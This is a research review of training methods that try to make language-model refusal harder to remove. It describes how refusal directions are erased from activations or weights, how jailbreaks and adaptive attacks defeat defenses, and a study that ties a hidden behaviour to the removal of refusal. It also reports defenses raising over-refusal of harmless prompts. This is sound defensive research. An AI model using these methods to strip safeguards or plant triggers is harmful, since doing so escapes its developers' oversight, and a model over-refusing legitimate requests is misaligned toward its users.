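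## Can other training methods spread refusal out?

Ordinary safety training does little to make a model learn a second way of refusing. Researchers have proposed alternatives that add backup ways of refusing, move the decision to refuse to another point in the reply, hide the refusal direction from measurement or change the pretraining text. These methods usually aim to make refusal harder to bypass or remove, which they can do without making it less concentrated. A low rate of harmful answers therefore doesn't prove that refusal has spread out.

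### Training with every known direction erased

The most direct attempt to build redundancy comes from Coalson and Hong, who wanted a model to keep refusing when one of its refusal directions fails. Their method runs in rounds, each with three steps:

1. Search the current model for a direction that controls refusal.
2. Add it to a list of all the directions found so far.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests while every direction on the list is erased, at every layer and token position.

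The model can't use any of the listed directions in the third step, so it has to learn another way to refuse, and the next round searches for that one. With $k$ directions on the list, erasing them changes an activation $h$ to

$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^\top h,$$

where the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same space as the directions. Subtracting each direction's contribution separately would remove any part they share more than once.

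The training data combine 5,000 harmful requests with 4,700 harmless ones. On the harmless requests, the method erases nothing and penalizes any KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The penalty is needed because backup routes can make a model refuse too readily. In the earlier example of a model that adds up its activations along two refusal directions, lowering the refusal level from 1.5 to 0.75 made either direction enough to trigger refusal. But the model would also refuse a harmless prompt on a sensitive subject that produces 0.4 along each direction, for a sum of 0.8. In Gemma 2 2B, the share of harmless prompts answered rose from 40.8% without the penalty to 94.5% at the highest penalty weight the researchers tried.

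The example refusals came from the original models, so they probably began in the same few standard ways. Varied openings may reduce a model's dependence on one direction, but this method seems to build redundancy without them. Refusals written by a different model worked less well.

### How far the redundancy goes

After this training, six kinds of jailbreak succeeded 1.6% of the time on average across five chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, down from about 28%. The best other training method Coalson and Hong tried averaged 2.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

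The retrained models complied with an average of 88.5% of harmless prompts across two sets. Compliance with ordinary instructions hardly changed, falling from 98.4% to 97.5%, but compliance with harmless XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones fell from 92.4% to 79.6%. On those XSTest prompts, Llama 2 7B fell from 72% to 46%. Compliance could fall further on unfamiliar borderline requests, since the training data included 200 other XSTest prompts.

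To test for redundancy, the researchers also erased a single refusal direction from each model. The table averages their results over four of the models, leaving out Qwen 2.5 14B.

| Added training | Successful jailbreaks | Harmful answers after erasing one direction | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 75.4% | 92.0% |
| All known directions erased | 1.8% | 2.5% | 75.5% |
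| One direction erased (DeepRefusal) | 3.4% | 11.8% | 56.5% |
| Disturbed activations inside the network | 2.4% | 22.4% | 55.0% |
| Disturbed token embeddings | 5.4% | 5.5% | 43.5% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 11.6% | 12.1% | 49.0% |

These tests changed only activations. The erasure results probably also apply to a weight edit that removes the same direction, because Arditi and colleagues found that the edit has the same effect as erasing the direction from activations. We can't infer from these results what further training on harmful answers would do.

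The retrained models also withstood the loss of individual neurons better. In three of the four original models, switching off neurons that mattered for safety led to harmful answers on at least 85% of requests, while general accuracy fell by less than 8%. After retraining, reaching that rate lowered general accuracy by about 19%. Refusal may have spread to more neurons, or it may have come to depend on neurons that other abilities also use. Either change would make refusal harder to remove without harming other abilities.

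It is unclear how many working routes to refusal the model has. Erasing all ten directions from the training list raised Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful answers to only 1%, but erasing one direction from a new search raised it to 17.0%. The redundancy seems strongest against the directions that training had already covered. The last five of the ten directions were also hardly active on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model mechanisms that no single direction can describe.

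Some of the later routes may instead stay inactive until the earlier ones fail. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, found that training can tie a behavior to the absence of a refusal direction. He trained copies of Qwen3 14B to write a harmless marker in response to certain prompts, erasing a refusal direction during training in some copies but not in others. Additional training terms preserved the models' normal behavior. The copies trained under erasure wrote the marker in 99.98% of replies after an edit removed refusal, but in only 0.55% before it. The other copies wrote it in 0.14% of replies after the edit and 78.31% before it. Coalson and Hong also train refusal only under erasure, so their method doesn't require a backup route to be active in normal use.

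A LoRA update of rank 128 worked about as well as full fine-tuning in the two models where both were tested. Rank 128 is small next to the thousands of dimensions in these models' weight matrices, so a fairly low-rank update can give a model several routes to refusal without making refusal depend on a single direction.

Training can spread refusal across more directions and still leave it largely dependent on the opening tokens of a reply. Retraining made Llama 3 8B's refusal much less dependent on one direction, but the model still gave harmful answers 83.5% to 87.5% of the time when its reply already contained the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer. The rate was at most 5.5% in the two Gemma models and Qwen 2.5 14B.

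Gemma 2 9B, however, still depended heavily on one direction after it was trained to recover from harmful openings and had learned to refuse later in a reply. Qi and colleagues had proposed this training as a remedy for shallow alignment. Coalson and Hong found that one kind of jailbreak succeeded 82.0% of the time both before and after the training. The jailbreak reduced activation along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that activation while the model wrote its reply cut the success rate to zero, while adding an equally large random vector left it at 80.0%. The same training reduced the dependence much more in the other three models.

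### Defending one direction

ReFAT, an earlier method, trains a model to keep refusing while one refusal direction is erased. DeepRefusal erases the direction at random layers and token positions, and adds training examples in which the reply begins with harmful content. Neither method keeps a growing list of directions to erase, so a model can meet the training goal by developing one new route to refusal or by making the existing route harder to suppress.

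DeepRefusal's results in the table fit this description. It resisted jailbreaks nearly as well as training with all known directions erased, but erasing one direction afterward produced more than four times as many harmful answers. In Llama 3 8B, erasing the most effective direction raised the rate of harmful answers to 37.5%. DeepRefusal also caused more over-refusal. On a newer model, Granite 4.1 8B, it lowered jailbreak success to 0.7%, compared with 1.9% for Coalson and Hong's method, but the model answered only 38% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 100% under Coalson and Hong's method.

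ReFAT did poorly in an independent test. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven defenses on eight chat models, using four kinds of weight edit and one test that begins the model's reply with an agreeable phrase. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the average harmfulness score over the five tests, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 with ReFAT and 0.50 without any added defense. On five of the eight models, ReFAT also scored below the undefended model on a combined measure of safety, response quality and general ability.

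These figures may understate how well the original ReFAT works. Coalson and Hong left it out of their comparison because it has no official implementation and they couldn't reliably reproduce its published results. If ReFAT works only with particular settings, it is less useful than its original results suggest, but an independent version still isn't a reliable test of the idea.

Abu Shairah and colleagues also proposed extended-refusal training, which tries to spread refusal over more token positions. Brugere and colleagues point out that the evidence for it comes from removing the same kind of direction, a difference of average activations. The trained model could still refuse without that direction because its refusals depend on another one.

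### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training makes small changes to a model's activations, chosen to do the most damage, and trains the model to behave well despite them. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) reported that this made refusal more concentrated. They had expected refusal to spread out, since the model can't rely on any one part of its activations.

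Abbas and colleagues compared three versions of the Llama 2 7B chat model. One had no added training, one was trained with disturbances to its token embeddings (the vectors that start the residual stream), and one had latent adversarial training, with the disturbances at layer 4. For each version, they subtracted the activations on 100 harmless prompts from those on 100 paired harmful prompts and measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along the main directions. They then erased each version's own refusal direction and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it refused.

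| Added training | Variation along first direction | Variation along second direction | Refused after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Disturbed embeddings | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Disturbed layer 4 | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

After latent adversarial training, the first two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation, up from about 54%, and most of the increase came from the second direction. Stable rank changed little because it depends only on the share along the first direction. If the shares measure squared size, stable rank is 1 divided by that share, which is about 2.0 for the original model, 2.3 with disturbed embeddings and 1.9 with latent adversarial training. Latent adversarial training therefore made the differences between harmful and harmless prompts more concentrated in two directions, but only slightly more concentrated in a single direction.

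The effect on refusal is also less clear than the paper suggests. After erasure, the original model refused 20.4% of requests and the latent version 16.9%, a gap that could easily be due to chance in a test of this size. The advantage of disturbing the embeddings is much larger. Coalson and Hong found that this method also did better on average, with 5.5% harmful answers after erasure, compared with 22.4% for disturbed activations.

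Their results also show that training can make a model more robust to jailbreaks without spreading refusal out. In Gemma 2 2B, latent adversarial training reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks from 40.9% to 3.3%. But the retrained model still gave harmful answers to 56.5% of requests after the difference of averages was erased from it.

Training can make a model resist jailbreaks by strengthening the direction it already uses for refusal. Suppose a harmful prompt produces a signal of 2 along that direction, and the model refuses when the signal is at least 1. A jailbreak that removes 83% of the signal, the largest reduction Coalson and Hong measured in their original models, leaves 0.34, so the model answers. If training raises the signal to 10, the same jailbreak leaves 1.7 and the model refuses. But erasing the direction still reduces the signal to 0, so the model answers despite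 the training.

Coalson and Hong used a variant of latent adversarial training that targets particular harmful replies, and it also protected Llama 2 7B against erasure. With one direction erased, the training reduced the rate of harmful answers from about 65% to 5%. Abbas and colleagues tested another variant on the same model and found no such protection, so the effect on concentration seems to depend on which disturbances the training uses.

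### Moving the decision into words

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that a short stretch of text determines the rest of a reply, and they try to use this. At every turn, their models write a brief assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, then the reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model when its final decision matches the conversation's known type (harmful or harmless) and is followed by a reply. In another, a separate classifier judges the reply, and the model may also redirect the user to something safe.

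The researchers trained and tested the models on conversations in which a harmful request develops over several turns. With the first version, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% in Qwen3 8B. Instructing the models to write an assessment and decision, without training them, achieved only part of this gain.

Both models refused harmless prompts more often. Llama's refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts rose from 10.0% to 20.4%, and Qwen's rose from 7.2% to 26.4%. On a second test of over-refusal, Qwen's rate rose from 15.6% to 56.8%.

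Unlike in shallow alignment, the change in the models' token predictions extended over the whole assessment, peaking near the decision and then fading. Ma and colleagues conclude that their method removes the single point of attack that shallow alignment creates, but in their other experiments safety still depended heavily on the written decision. Replacing it could make the reply safer or less safe, and forcing it to "refuse" made every reply safe, even before training. Removing the decision from the format reduced safety more than any other change they tried, and training on only the text up to and including the decision was enough to change the replies.

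Training also made the replies harder to turn unsafe by changing the decision, so the decision isn't the trained models' only safeguard. Still, the method moves the decision point more than it adds new ones. In practice, it helps that a developer can read the decision and reward it without relying on a classifier to judge the reply. But changes in token predictions can't show how many internal directions carry the decision. The tests also replayed prepared conversations, and Ma and colleagues leave users who adapt to the model's answers as an open problem.

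### Hiding the direction

INSEP, the method that Brugere and colleagues propose, makes the refusal direction hard to measure. The usual difference of averages gives a useful direction when activations on harmful and harmless prompts are far apart. Let $p$ be an activation's position along this direction. INSEP lowers the separability

$$d = \frac{(\bar p_{\text{harmful}} - \bar p_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\text{Var}(p_{\text{harmful}}) + \text{Var}(p_{\text{harmless}})}.$$

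If the averages are 3 and 0 and both variances are 1, $d$ is 9/2, or 4.5. Moving the harmful average to 0.2 reduces $d$ to 0.02, and the two groups then overlap almost completely. Shrinking all the activations by the same factor wouldn't reduce $d$, because the numerator and denominator would shrink in proportion.

At each step, INSEP picks the harmful and harmless prompts that are easiest to tell apart, recomputes the direction, and trains the model to reduce $d$. Other parts of the training preserve the model's existing refusals and its answers to harmless requests, and teach it to refuse even after an agreeable opening. The model therefore has to keep refusing while the usual estimate of the refusal direction becomes less informative.

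Training can hide the refusal direction without spreading out the mechanism. Suppose refusal depends on one activation, $x$, and the model refuses when $|x|$ is greater than 1. Half of the harmful prompts produce $x = 2$, the other half produce $x = -2$, and harmless prompts produce 0. The harmful and harmless averages are both 0, so subtracting them finds nothing, but erasing $x$ would stop every refusal. INSEP might prevent this arrangement, because it could pick only the harmful prompts at 2 and find that they are easy to separate. But a low $d$ by itself shows only that one measurement fails to find the direction.

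A refusal mechanism can also be spread out and still be easy to detect. In Coalson and Hong's retrained Llama 3 8B, five of the ten listed directions were still clearly more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, but erasing them didn't stop the refusals.

Searching for directions by their effect on refusal, instead of by a difference of averages, would help distinguish the two cases. Coalson and Hong ran such a search on their retrained models, and it found the direction that raised Llama 3's harmful answers to 17.0%. Brugere and colleagues didn't test a direction found this way on their retrained models. Refusal largely survived even those of their weight edits that remove several directions, but these edits also estimate their directions from activations.

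Within these limits, INSEP had the highest combined score on all eight models, averaging 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.47 for the undefended models and 0.56 for the next-best method. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 7B. ART trains against a simulated erasure at the most vulnerable layer, while AMRA disguises the refusal activations and adjusts the parts of the network that use them.

| Added defense | Average harm score | Harmless requests answered | Coherent replies |
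|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 95% | 99% |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 94% | 100% |
| ART | 0.35 | 94% | 98% |
| AMRA | 0.06 | 67% | 54% |

AMRA had the lowest harm score, but nearly half of its replies were incoherent. The score alone is misleading because a model that writes nonsense gives little harmful advice. It was also misleading for latent adversarial training on Llama 3.2 1B, where the harm score was 0.003 but the model wrongly refused 86% of harmless requests. On Qwen, INSEP increased over-refusal by only about one percentage point.

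### Safety measures in pretraining

A developer can also change the pretraining data by removing harmful text, rewriting it or adding comments about safety. For example, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removes text about biological threats, and *Safety Pretraining* combines filtering with rewriting.

These methods can produce a model that refuses harmful requests or one that lacks the knowledge to answer them. A model that refuses may still know the answer, so it matters how easily an edit can remove the refusal. If the model lacks the knowledge, it has little harmful information to give even if it never refuses, so its safety doesn't come from refusal being more spread out.

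In practice it can be hard to remove knowledge without removing something useful. *Beyond Safe Data* tested this with small models trained on an artificial collection of medical facts. Some texts stated which harmful outcome a drug causes, something a patient might reasonably ask. Others, which counted as unsafe, started from a harmful outcome and named a drug that causes it. The models learned to refuse requests for the unsafe kind of information.

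Leaving the unsafe texts out of pretraining didn't remove the models' ability to give harmful answers. They gave them 30.6% of the time when the reply had already been started for them, and 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. They had evidently learned to work backward from the permitted facts. Removing every text that mentioned a harmful outcome brought both rates close to zero, but it did so by leaving the models with less knowledge, and their accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

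*Beyond Safe Data* instead keeps useful knowledge and teaches the model to judge what it reads and writes. A small classifier labels each passage of pretraining text as safe or unsafe, and this label, called a reflection, is placed after the passage. If the label is "unsafe", the text ends there, so the model learns to stop. In the artificial medical setting, reflections reduced the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, and accuracy on safe questions was 75.0%. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, pretrained on web text and then post-trained, reflections also made jailbreaks less successful, including those that begin the model's reply with an agreeable phrase.

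The reflections recur throughout a reply, so the model has many chances to stop. This spreads safety over token positions, but not necessarily over directions. Each reflection is a choice between the words "Safe" and "Unsafe", which always depends on one direction at the end of the network. If the same internal signal controls every verdict, removing it could disable all of them.

The attack success rates in *Beyond Safe Data* don't settle whether pretraining can spread refusal out. A better test would be to give the same safety training to two base models, one pretrained with reflections and one without, and compare how many directions an edit has to erase before each model stops refusing. For a model trained on filtered data, the test would also need requests the model can answer, because a lack of knowledge could look like robust refusal.

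Some evidence suggests that pretraining makes the behavior more persistent. When fine-tuned on harmful answers, models that learned reflections only in post-training lost them sooner than models that had also practiced them in pretraining. But the strongest results assume that a developer controls both the fine-tuning and the way people use the model, and so can mix safety examples into the new training data and prompt the model to begin with a reflection. With these protections, harmful answers stayed at 7.0% after fine-tuning on harmful data. Without them, the rate was 79.5%, and even harmless fine-tuning raised it from zero to 20.75%. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune and prompt it without these protections.

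### Tests that adapt to the defense

Erasing the original model's refusal direction can make any defense that changes directions look strong, because that direction may no longer control refusal in the retrained model. Coalson and Hong accounted for the new training in three of their six kinds of jailbreak by optimizing them against each retrained model. They also tried thousands of random variations of each request on two models. At least one variation succeeded for 14% of requests to Llama 2 7B and 12% of requests to Gemma 2 2B, compared with 98% and 82% before the added training. The redundancy helped a great deal, but a persistent user could succeed more often than the 1.6% success rate for a fixed set of jailbreaks suggests.

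Russinovich reviews how other defenses performed against attacks adapted to them. In ART's own evaluation, between 49% and 68% of attempts still got past it, depending on the kind of erasure. Another method adds a false signal for harmful prompts so that the usual measurement finds the wrong direction. Estimating the direction again restored the attack success rate to 65%. Other defenses that hide the direction may fail in the same way, although INSEP differs in recomputing the direction throughout training. Brugere and colleagues estimated new directions on each INSEP model, but from prompts that largely overlapped with those used to train it. They also report that the defense held when the direction came from entirely separate prompts.

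Fine-tuning is a harder test because it can change far more than one direction. Brugere and colleagues treat harmful fine-tuning as a separate problem and didn't include it in their comparison. Even if refusal survives the erasure of several directions, we can't infer how much training on harmful answers it would survive, because such training could weaken every route to refusal at once. Russinovich cites work in which adaptive fine-tuning defeated defenses designed to resist it, while leaving the models' other abilities intact.

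His own method assumes that an edit will remove refusal, and trains the model to then give plausible but wrong answers to hazardous requests. In seven of the eight models he tested, between 51% and 90% of those answers contained an error serious enough to make them fail. Because the protection comes from these wrong answers, refusal itself can remain as concentrated as before.
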